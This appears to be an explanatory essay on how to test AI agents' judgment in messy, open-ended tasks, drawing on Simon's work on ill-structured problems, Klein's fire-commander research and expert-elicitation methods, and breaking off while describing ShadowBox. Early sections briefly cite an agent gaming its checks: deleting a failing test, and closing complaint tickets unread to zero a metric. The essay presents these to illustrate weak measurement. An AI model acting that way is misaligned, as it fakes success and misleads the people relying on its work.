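# Testing AI Judgment in Messy, Ill-Structured Situations

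## What makes a situation ill-structured, and what does judgment mean in one?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Researchers mostly test agents on tasks with a clear instruction and an answer that a program can check, but much of the work people would like to give agents has neither. For example, an engineer at a software company might ask an agent to fix code that fails a test, which is a small program that checks whether the code behaves as it should. The agent reads the code, changes it, runs the test again and stops when the test succeeds. Later, a manager tells the same agent that customers are complaining and asks it to sort it out. The manager doesn't say which customers are complaining, what "sorted out" would look like or what caused the complaints, which could be the software, billing or a badly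 worded announcement. The agent could apologise to everyone, refund the angriest customers or look for a fault, and the right first step depends on what the problem is.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes agents as systems that carry out complex tasks and use tools in pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds "uncertain outcomes along the way", which distinguishes the manager's request from the engineer's.

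### Simon's account of structure

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, analysed the difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He observed that "ill structured" was a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object": people applied it to whatever failed to be well structured. So he began from the other side, with six marks of a well-structured problem:

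1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. There is a problem space, meaning a representation that can hold the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The same space can hold the moves from one state to another, both the permitted ones and those the solver merely contemplates.
4. It also has room for anything the solver may learn about the problem.
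5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of those actions accurately.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The failing test nearly meets the list's requirements. Running the test is the criterion, the versions of the code are the states, and edits are the moves. The complaints don't meet the first requirement or most of the others. Even the engineer's request isn't entirely well-structured, though, because the engineer wanted working software and the test is only a proxy for that. An agent that deletes the failing check removes the failure but leaves the fault in place.

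Simon treated the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems as a matter of degree, which depends on the solver's powers as well as on the problem. His best example was chess. In principle every position has a best move, but no player can compute it, so players rely on rough estimates of how good a position is. When the opponent replies unexpectedly, the player has to reconsider what the problem is. On this view, chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

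The same pattern appears in Simon's account of an architect who is told little more than to design a house. The client's budget and family size leave nearly everything open, and the possible materials, which for Simon include ice and camel hides, are endless. The architect makes progress by calling up one part of the job at a time. Thinking about heating, for example, brings to mind the indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat, which together make a small problem with a definite answer. In Simon's model, a problem solver working inside the current problem space alternates with a second mechanism, which notices features of the situation and repeatedly changes the space using information from memory or from the world.

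This way of working is weakest where the parts have to fit together. A later step can undo an earlier one, and some requirements never come to mind. An agent handling the complaints could write fifty excellent replies without noticing that the refunds it promised breach company policy.

Simon concluded that the world presents only ill-structured problems, which become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver. Some critics of early AI argued that this preparation was the real problem solving. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem. But Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them. For testing agents, this concession matters more than the rebuttal, because a test author who writes a clear instruction and a program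 to check the answer has already done the structuring, and the agent's score covers only the work that remains.

An ill-structured problem comes without a goal, a set of options or a test of success, so the solver has to work them out. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) uses a similar idea, calling a task ill-defined when no fixed objective standard can determine success, so assessing it takes interpretation or judgment. Its two cases are following an instruction with many interlocking constraints and turning a written description into a diagram. In both, the user still makes a fairly full request, and the difficulty falls mainly on whoever grades the result. With the customer complaints, the difficulty starts earlier, because the agent has to work out what the request should have been.

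### Judgment, benchmarks and construct validity

Judgment means deciding what is going on, what matters most and what to do when no rule or instruction settles it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, on the ground that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic also acknowledges that judgment adapts to new cases but sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". A developer that prefers judgment to rules therefore also has to work out how to measure it.

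Researchers usually compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scoring agents on large suites of automatically graded tasks remains the predominant approach, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The cleanest score comes from a program that inspects the state of the world after the agent has finished. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the examples of a database in a customer-service simulator and a passing test suite for a coding agent. This kind of check suits the engineer's request well, but it is hard to know what the program should inspect for the manager's request. It could count open complaints, but an agent can bring that number to zero by closing every ticket without reading it.

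That count would have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Psychologists needed it for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI by treating a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Either the task or the metric can fail to represent the phenomenon. Zhou and Shbita demonstrated one failure on IFEval, a test of instruction following that relies on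 formatting rules a program can check. They tested a dummy that answered every prompt with the same meaningless string of letters. It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, an early language model.

A review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, which Bean and colleagues conducted with 29 experts, indicates how common weak links are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The sample ends in 2024, so it excludes the newer workplace benchmarks for agents, but it is good evidence of the field's habits when it began building them.

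### Eight features of natural settings

Researchers who study human decisions met the same difficulty decades earlier. Their laboratory experiments mostly gave students unfamiliar problems with fixed options and small stakes, and the results transferred poorly to hospitals and command posts. Naturalistic decision making (NDM) developed in response, as the study of how usually experienced people decide in real settings with uncertainty, time pressure and high stakes. The field took shape at a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, on 25–27 September 1989, where the US Army Research Institute brought together more than 30 specialists in areas from medicine and weather forecasting to nuclear plant control. The workshop led to the book *Decision Making in Action* (1993), by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues.

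Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly wrote its opening chapter. They cite a 1980 finding by Ebbesen and Konecni that judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a laboratory simulation than in the courtroom, because the simulation left out things that mattered in court. An experimenter who had only the simulation would have drawn wrong conclusions about real sentencing.

Orasanu and Connolly list eight features that complicate decisions outside the laboratory. They draw them from three scenarios: a fire in an apartment building, a banker with agonising facial pain that a neurologist diagnoses in five minutes after several practitioners have failed, and a computer-memory company deciding whether to rush out a product after a rival's announcement. The table gives an example of each feature from their chapter and a counterpart from the customer complaints.

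| Feature | Example from Orasanu and Connolly | In the complaints case |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-structured problems | The fire commander arrives knowing almost nothing about the fire | The agent has to find out what has gone wrong |
| Uncertain, changing environments | A small fire five minutes ago may be a large one now | New complaints arrive while the agent reads the old ones |
| Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals | The commander's aim moves from protecting property to saving lives | Generous refunds calm customers and cost money |
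| Action and feedback loops | A physician prescribes a drug partly to see whether the patient responds | A trial fix for ten customers shows whether the diagnosis is right |
| Time stress | The company's managers have one weekend to settle their strategy | Customers cancel while the agent investigates |
| High stakes | Lives and a building depend on the commander's orders | A wrong message to every customer is hard to take back |
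| Multiple players | Marketing and development press the chief executive for opposite decisions | Support, billing and engineering each know part of the story |
| Organisational goals and norms | Standard operating procedures guide choices alongside personal preference | Refund rules and legal review limit what the agent may promise |

The list comes with the caveat that it is not a strict definition, and few settings have all eight features at their most severe. It works better as a way to describe how strongly each feature is present. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since taken a similar approach with its messiness score, which counts the untidy features of AI tasks.

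### A single choice or a cycle

The effect of the eight features on a decision is clearest in the fire. A crew reaches a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke or flames at the front, walks round the side and finds, through a basement window, that the laundry chute is burning and the fire has reached the basement ceiling. He sends the crew to the first and second floors to fight it from above with hoses, but they report that it has already passed the second floor. Back at the front, he now sees smoke pouring from the eaves and realises that the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor and run along the corridor. He calls for a second unit and tells his crew to stop fighting the fire and search room by room for people. Everyone gets out, but the building is gutted.

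Traditional research, in Orasanu and Connolly's account, concentrated on what they call the decision event, the moment at which someone surveys a known set of options and picks the best. An analyst could force the fire into that form. The options $a$ would include sending the crew to the basement, searching for residents and protecting the neighbouring buildings. The analyst would rate each option on several dimensions, such as lives saved, property preserved and risk to the crew, writing $r_i(a)$ for its rating on dimension $i$. Each dimension would also get a weight $w_i$ for its importance, and the commander should then take the option with the highest total:

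$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(a)$$

Orasanu and Connolly consider such methods useful when there is time and the consequences justify the labour, as in choosing a site for a nuclear power plant. On the fireground, the inputs are unreliable. At the basement window, the commander would have based every rating on the belief that this was a basement fire, and within minutes that belief was false. Recalculating after each new observation would help, but he would still have to decide for himself to go back and look at the front of the building, and to think of any options missing from the formula.

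Orasanu and Connolly describe decision making as a cycle rather than a single event. The decision maker defines the problem, forms an idea of what a reasonable solution would look like, acts, checks the effects and repeats the process. The commander used hoses on the lower floors because of his first reading of the fire, and the crew's report from inside was part of the evidence that this reading was wrong. The scenario is a sketch adapted from Gary Klein's research on fire commanders, so it illustrates the cycle but does not prove that experts generally work this way. It also shows how hard such decisions are to score. A grader who counted survivors would give the commander full marks and one who looked at the building would not, but neither result would settle whether he should have checked the upper floors before committing his crew.

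A test of judgment has to examine the skills that keep the cycle on course, and three of them are distinct enough to test separately. The first is recognising cues, the pieces of information from which an informed observer can tell what is happening or about to happen, such as the smoke at the eaves that meant a fire on the top floor. The second is setting priorities, as in the order to drop the hoses and search for people. The third is mental simulation, which means imagining how a course of action would unfold to see whether it will work and where it may fail. Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model combines recognition and simulation to explain how experienced people decide.

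## How do experienced people decide when the situation is unclear?

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reported that fire commanders under time pressure usually considered only one course of action. When Gary Klein's research team began interviewing firefighters in 1985, they expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. They thought even this was a radical idea, because standard theory held that people compare many options.

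### The fire commander study

The team interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. The officers averaged 23 years of firefighting, and all had at least 12. Each described at least one demanding incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through it on a timeline and asked what the officer had seen and known at each stage. The interviews covered 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The apartment fire that spread up the laundry chute was one of them.

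The researchers divided each incident into decision points, moments when the commander had at least two possible courses of action. The commanders rarely felt that they had decided anything. If a commander couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. They identified 156 decision points, about five per incident, and the commanders made most of these decisions in under a minute.

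For each decision point, the coders recorded the alternatives, the time available, the experience the decision required and how the officer chose. The table shows how many times officers used each way of choosing. It lists separately a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which the researchers treated as three incidents.

| How the commander chose | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
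| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 114 |
| Was reminded of one particular past event | 0 | 3 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 |
| Picked from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 |
| Applied a rule that a novice could follow | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

The researchers counted the first two rows together as recognition, which accounted for 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%. Commanders compared options at 18 points, just under 12%, and even then they usually decided by one overriding consideration, such as safety or speed. For example, one commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose to use a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

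The local chiefs at the pumping station were experienced firefighters, but they had never seen a fire like this one. A tank had ruptured in midwinter, the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high, and there was no water on the site. The chiefs argued for two days over what to do and spent a third day planning. They then called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what was needed. The chiefs compared options at eight of 22 decision points in this fire, against ten of 134 elsewhere.

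The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The interviewers helped identify the decision points, and a team that included more routine orders among them would have found a higher share of recognition. Members of Klein's team checked one another's coding but did not measure how often independent coders would agree. They also studied how the commanders decided, not how well, so the 81% does not measure success.

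### The cues behind recognition

The coders kept a checklist of nine kinds of information that shaped a commander's understanding. It covers the fire, including the colour, amount and toxicity of the smoke; the building's materials and age; the places the fire could move to; the weather; the danger to occupants and crew; the progress of the attack; the available resources; and the current goal.

A novice could learn this list quickly. The commanders' skill was in knowing what each item should look like and when it should change. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the place where the fire was burning, the smoke would have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. An observer who didn't expect the change couldn't have noticed that it was missing.

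This is also why the coders found no rules that a novice could safely apply. Everyone on a fireground knows to leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but it is hard to tell when a collapse is near. The evidence may be a slight sponginess underfoot, which firefighters learn to recognise only by walking on both sound and weak roofs.

### The recognition-primed decision model

In the RPD model, a person first recognises a situation as typical of a kind they have met before. From this, they know which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people normally do in such a case. In the simplest version, they then take that normal action.

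If time allows or something seems doubtful, the person mentally simulates the action before taking it. For example, the leader of a rescue squad reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver trapped inside. Other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool, but he had noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports and thought his crew might be able to push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the angle of the lift and where a support would go behind the driver's back, then ran through it again. He found no problem and gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

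When the simulation exposes a flaw, the person adapts the action or moves on to another. Klein and colleagues describe a commander called to a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. He first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning her over would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He considered a rescue strap and rejected it for the same reasons, then looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough. Finally he thought of the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These buckle easily from behind. He went through four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

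During the rescue, the woman slipped through her ladder belt and fell, because she was slender and the belts are made to fit over thick protective coats. A ladder crew below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. Mental simulation had helped him reject bad ideas, but he could only use it to test ideas he had already thought of.

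Simon had earlier proposed that people "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. The RPD model explains how they can find such an option quickly, because experience brings a plausible one to mind first. Deciding this way also gives the commander something to do at every moment. The weighted formula that Orasanu and Connolly contrast with the apartment fire would produce no recommendation until someone had rated five options on six dimensions, which takes thirty ratings.

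Other theories had already tried to reduce that work. In Amos Tversky's "elimination by aspects", a person considers one dimension at a time and discards every option that falls short on it, until only one remains. The person still needs a full set of options at the start, and the remaining option may be unacceptable on a dimension they haven't considered. In a theory closer to what the commanders did, people consider options one at a time and reject any that fails a fixed standard. The commanders, however, imagined carrying out the plan and looked for problems instead of checking it against a list of standards.

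Recognition can also be wrong. In the model, the expectations that come with recognition help people notice the error. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and sprayed it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. He credited a "sixth sense". The researchers thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. The violated expectation was enough to make him abandon the plan before he understood what the fire was doing.

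### Explaining a situation that doesn't fit

That firefighter escaped without working out what was happening, but many people have to keep trying until they understand the situation. Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced the data-frame theory in 2006 to describe this process, called sensemaking, and Klein, Phillips, Rall and Peluso developed the theory in a 2007 chapter. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* calls it the most popular theory of sensemaking among NDM researchers.

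A frame is a person's current explanation of a situation. A few early observations suggest a frame, which then guides what the person looks for and treats as relevant. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Gary Klein's website, describes people as both fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. On this account, people don't neutrally gather all the facts before interpreting them.

The plastics factory fire happened two decades before the theory, but it illustrates the main things people do with a frame. The commander's first frame was a simple fire at the front of a small building. If the smoke had turned white, he would have elaborated that frame by adding a detail that fitted. When it stayed dark, he had reason to question the frame and look for fire elsewhere. Meanwhile, a captain on the roof reported that things were getting out of hand in a large rear wing that the commander didn't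 know existed. The captain felt that the commander gave this report too little weight. In the theory's terms, the commander was preserving his frame by discounting evidence against it. The captain had to climb down and repeat the report face to face before the commander would reconsider. Replacing the frame with one of a large fire under the rear roof changed the meaning of what the crews had already noticed.

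Preserving a frame is sometimes right, because reports can be mistaken. Every roof feels spongy to inexperienced firefighters, for example. The theory describes the choice between doubting the report and doubting the explanation, but it doesn't predict which one a person will doubt or specify which one they should. It is more useful as a guide to what an observer should look for: whether someone notices the misfit, how they check it, and how much contrary evidence they explain away before changing their mind.

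### Less experience and less familiar decisions

If recognition comes from experience, people with less experience should deliberate more. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) summarises a 1987 test of this by Calderwood, Crandall and Klein, who compared highly experienced commanders with relative newcomers. The newcomers compared options more often and relied on recognition less, but across the whole study, commanders compared options at fewer than 12.5% of decision points. They deliberated more often about what was happening than about what to do.

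Taynor and colleagues then tested the model in a setting that suited it less. Two observers lived for eight days with the teams in charge of a group of forest fires that burned more than 25,000 acres and took about 4,000 people to fight. The 17 commanders they studied had a median of 24 years' experience but seldom saw the fire themselves. At 88% of the 110 decision points, they relied on something another person had recently told them. Many decisions took minutes or hours instead of seconds.

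This time the coders rated separately how the commander identified the situation and how he chose a response. Two coders independently rated a sample of 18 decision points and agreed on 89% of them for the situation and 94% for the response. Commanders relied on recognition for both steps at 51% of all decision points. The earlier figure of 81% came from cruder coding, which would have counted as recognition some cases in which a commander weighed rival explanations of the situation, so the difference doesn't show a decline in the use of recognition.

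The researchers also distinguished functional decisions, such as where to cut a fire line, from organisational ones, which involved negotiating with other sections, managing staff or competing for scarce crews.

| | Functional (79 decision points) | Organisational (31 decision points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 68% | 68% |
| Compared options for the response | 38% | 61% |
| Used recognition for both steps | 56% | 39% |

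The difference in comparing options was statistically significant, but the difference in the last row was not. The first row shows that the commanders recognised organisational problems as readily as fires but less often knew straight away what to do about them. When they identified a problem immediately, they responded automatically 75% of the time if it was functional and 33% of the time if it was organisational, although the second figure is based on only nine cases. Someone can therefore understand a situation without knowing how to respond, and a test that scored only the final action would not distinguish between these two abilities.

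Taynor and colleagues attribute the gap to practice, since these commanders had risen through years of fighting fires and had less training in managing people. That is plausible, but organisational decisions also tend to involve people's competing interests, so the study can't separate the effect of less experience from that of a different kind of problem.

### First moves in chess

None of the fire studies could establish whether the first option a person thought of was a good one, because there is no known correct decision to compare it with. Chess moves are easier to judge, because grandmasters and computer programs can grade each one. Chess also has a measure of skill, the Elo rating, which is based on a player's results against other players.

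Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, showed four chess positions to 34 players. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, graded the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move available). Among the ten masters, rated 2,400 or higher, the first candidate was significantly better than the second and third. The weaker groups showed no such order. Extra time improved the weaker players' moves but not the masters', although the test for that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

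The finding agrees with a 1995 study by Klein and colleagues, in which strong players also tended to produce their best moves first. *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) puts more weight on slow thought. In that study, both the tournament players and the stronger experts, whose average rating was 2,194, benefited from more deliberation. The two results are compatible because those experts ranked well below the masters.

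Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same positions to 92 mostly weaker players in a larger replication, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. The first move players thought of was not significantly better than the later ones, and they kept it as their final choice only 37% of the time. The researchers concluded that going with the first idea becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. Their sample had too few top players to check the result for masters, so within this pair of studies, the evidence for the masters' advantage still comes from ten people and four positions.

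Stronger players tended to list more moves than weaker ones, clearly so in the replication, though both teams had expected the opposite. Considering only one option is therefore not in itself a sign of expertise. A fire commander may stop at one because it is good enough and the building is burning, while a chess master asked for alternatives can easily supply them. Counting the options someone mentions would be a poor way to measure their judgment.

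Chess also tests only part of the RPD model. Players can see the whole board and the aim of the game never changes, so they never have to discover a hidden fact, such as a fire in the basement. The studies support the claim that extensive experience can produce a good first option, but they don't show how well people work out what kind of situation they are in.

### Can commanders report how they decided?

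Most of the evidence from fires comes from people describing their own thoughts afterward. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't do this accurately, citing experiments in which participants were unaware of what had influenced them. A commander who weighed two options for half a second might forget doing so, or might prefer an account in which he simply knew what to do.

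Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than why they acted, because asking why invites theorising. The interviewers had also looked first for deliberation and calculation, the opposite of what they eventually found, and the officers firmly denied having considered the alternatives the interviewers suggested. So the officers were probably not just trying to please them, but their memories could still have been wrong. The researchers accepted this and offered their model as a hypothesis suggested by the interviews, not a proven one.

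The wildfire study offers a partial check on whether forgetting skewed the commanders' accounts. Interviewers collected 50 decision points during the fire, nearly all within two days of the decision, and the other 60 three or five months later. Commanders recognized the situation instantly and responded automatically in 38% of the first group and 23% of the second. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and if commanders had forgotten their deliberations over time, the second percentage would be expected to be higher than the first.

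Direct observation gives stronger evidence. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 British incident commanders and recorded 33 real incidents. They coded the footage as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out, and confirmed their coding with the commanders, who watched the recordings within 24 hours. Official guidance assumed that commanders do these three things in that order. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight from the first assessment to action. The pattern held whether or not the incident was urgent, so time pressure alone doesn't explain it.

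The footage supports the RPD model's claim that commanders usually act without a separate stage of choosing. It offers less support for mental simulation, because Cohen-Hatton and colleagues rarely saw commanders anticipate how events would develop. A commander can silently imagine a rescue without a camera picking it up, so this result doesn't refute that part of the model, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from interviews. More experienced commanders did not move from assessment to action more often than others, although nearly all commanders did so this often that a difference would have been hard to detect. Neither this study nor the original one assessed whether the decisions were good.

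Training can change commanders' habit of skipping the plan. Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, tested training designed to encourage explicit planning and found that it changed how commanders made decisions. The way researchers pose a problem may matter too, because a written scenario can draw out careful reasoning that the same person might not do at a fire. Rake and Njå, who observed and interviewed commanders in Norway and Sweden, reported in 2009 that commanders deliberated more when discussing hypothetical scenarios than they appeared to at real incidents. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues caution that answers to hypothetical scenarios may not represent what commanders do on the job.

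## How is human judgment drawn out and tested?

Test writers have to know what a capable person would see in a situation before they can ask whether someone else sees it. The critical decision method is an interview for collecting this information. Interviewers took fire commanders back through a particular fire and could recover what the commanders had noticed and expected. ShadowBox, SAGAT (which pauses the situation to ask questions) and the US nursing licence exam put other people into a situation and score their answers.

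### The critical decision method

Gary Klein's team turned the fire commander interviews into a procedure that other researchers could repeat. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it in detail. It is still widely used. A 2022 systematic review, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, counts 36 studies that used it, more than used any other method of drawing out expert knowledge.

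The interviewer and the expert choose one real incident and go through it several times. Klein and MacGregor preferred incidents from the previous three months, though they found that people still remembered vivid ones clearly after a year or more. The incident should be one that a less experienced person might have handled badly, since an expert's account of a routine case may contain nothing a beginner doesn't know. Incidents involving mistakes are also useful. On the first pass, the expert tells the whole story and the interviewer asks only for clarification.

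On the second pass, they build a timeline of what happened, how long it took and what the expert knew at each stage. A sketch map often helps. The interviewer marks the decision points and the moments when the expert's understanding changed. Klein and MacGregor distinguish an elaboration, in which new information makes the existing goals more specific, from a shift, in which the expert drops those goals and adopts others. Shifts are especially useful to a test builder because they mark where someone could easily have carried on with the wrong plan.

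In the third pass, the interviewer deepens the account by asking specific questions, called probes, at each marked point. The table gives possible wordings, with answers that Klein and MacGregor report from studies of firefighters and soldiers.

| Probe | A question the interviewer might ask | An answer from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see or hear at this point? | A commander judged the heat of a fire from the colour of the smoke |
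| Causes | What was driving events? | The construction of a roof determined whether a crew could go onto it |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve, and did that change? | A commander saw that the fire was too advanced to put out and switched to evacuating residents |
| Past cases | Did this remind you of anything? | A commander recalled a billboard that fell when its supports burned, and moved the crowd back |
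| Missing information | What would you have liked to know? | Command staff wanted more precise locations for the enemy and their own forces |
| Errors | What did you misjudge? | A tank cadet chose a poor observation position without sensing what the enemy and the other crews could see |

On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks what the expert would have done. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, used all four passes with ten infectious disease specialists. They asked, for example, how the doctor would have responded to a different pathogen. If the response would have been exactly the same, the identity of the pathogen wasn't driving the decision, however much the doctor talked about it earlier. A test builder can use such answers to work out which details of a scenario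 must stay fixed and which can vary without changing the right response.

The specialists also said they often chose to watch and wait instead of prescribing an antibiotic. One said that prescribing feels like doing something, even when it is inappropriate, and that colleagues forgive a complication from treatment more readily than one that follows a decision not to treat. A scoring scheme that gives points for each action would mark these doctors down for waiting, even though it was a good decision.

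Klein and MacGregor turned their interviews into several products. The most useful for testing is the critical cue inventory, a list of the signs experts relied on and the context in which each one mattered. Their inventory from paramedics listed signs that someone was having a heart attack, or was about to have one, before the standard symptoms appeared, and it became the basis for a training video. The method also works outside emergencies. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* used it with programmers who were expert at debugging complex computer systems, which is close to the work many AI agents do.

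Choosing whom to interview is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service don't always reflect ability, that the best people may be too busy, and that the less talkative ones may decline. According to *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*, five or six interviews are usually enough to reach saturation, the point where more interviews add little. That seems plausible when the experts do similar work, but less so when they belong to rival schools of practice.

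The critical decision method also favours unusual cases by design, and an agent that handles crises well may still handle routine work poorly. *Designing for implementation* (2026), a study of how hospital trauma teams screen patients for partner violence, paired the method with applied cognitive task analysis, a second interview technique that covers routine work.

### What neonatal nurses knew

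Nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes suspect that a premature baby has an infection before laboratory tests confirm it, and many attribute this to intuition. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported two studies of such nurses in 1993. An interview technique called the critical decision method drew out more information than other interviews, and the nurses' accounts included signs of infection that were missing from the medical and nursing literature. According to the summary of a related research grant on Grantome, a funding database, experienced and novice nurses would also evaluate whether the resulting profile of nurses' decisions was valid and useful.

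A test written from textbooks would have left these signs out, and a nurse who acted on them might have lost marks. But experienced nurses' belief that these are signs of infection doesn't prove that they are. To find out, researchers would have to compare the signs with later diagnoses, including for babies who showed the signs and stayed well.

A later study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), shows how to collect both kinds of case. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a baby's bowel. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello asked each nurse for an incident in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which they had wrongly suspected it and one in which they had missed it. A test built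 only from correct suspicions could reward a nurse who suspected the disease in every baby.

Militello divided the incidents wherever the nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 segments, about four per incident. For each segment, coders recorded the cues, how worried the nurse was, whether the nurse suspected the disease and what the nurse did. Two people independently coded 24 of the segments. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was about 0.81 for cues and 0.82 for level of concern but only 0.50 for the nurse's actions. The lower agreement on actions is a warning for anyone who plans to have graders label what an agent did, since actions might seem the most objective thing to code.

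Nursing texts of the time mostly listed the signs without separating early from late ones. From the interviews, Militello built a framework that connects groups of signs to a response:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or undigested milk in the stomach, lead the nurse to watch for more.
- Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually lead the nurse to alert a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the baby's feeds.
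- Any late bowel sign, such as a discoloured or hard abdomen, means that the baby needs immediate attention.

The meaning of a sign depended on the other signs present. Nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 29% of the segments at the lowest level of concern, 45% and 44% at the middle levels, and only 19% at the highest. A checklist that gave it a fixed number of points would therefore have tracked their concern poorly.

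Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to assess babies differently from the five less experienced ones, but found few differences. She suggested that two years of nursing, the minimum in the less experienced group, may be enough to learn the skill. With only five people in that group, the study could also have missed a real difference.

All such interviews rest on memory and on the researcher's interpretation of what people say. Muntean (2012), in *Nursing clinical decision-making*, examined about 200 articles on how nurses decide, and found that nearly all of them either used a single coder or gave no figure for agreement between coders. He adds that interviews pick up what is peculiar to one person or hospital. Asking nurses to think aloud while they work avoids relying on memory and captures more decisions than observation does, but talking may change how they think. Muntean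 advises using interviews to search broadly for what might matter, then confirming the results by other means. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, moved toward this by combining interviews about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a study to establish consensus among experts. They used the results to design simulation training for student nurses.

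### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for events few of them had ever faced, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. In 2008 he devised the training method that became ShadowBox. It lets people compare their thinking with that of experts who aren't in the room.

The organiser first writes a realistic scenario, with maps or pictures if they help, and stops it at several decision points. Each point offers a list of options, typically three to six, which may be actions to take, goals to put first, cues to watch or information to seek. A panel of experts ranks the options and explains its reasons. The organiser combines their answers and keeps a minority view where they can't agree. Trainees then go through the same scenario, rank the options and write down their own reasons. After each decision point, they see the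 panel's ranking and reasons and note what the experts saw that they had missed.

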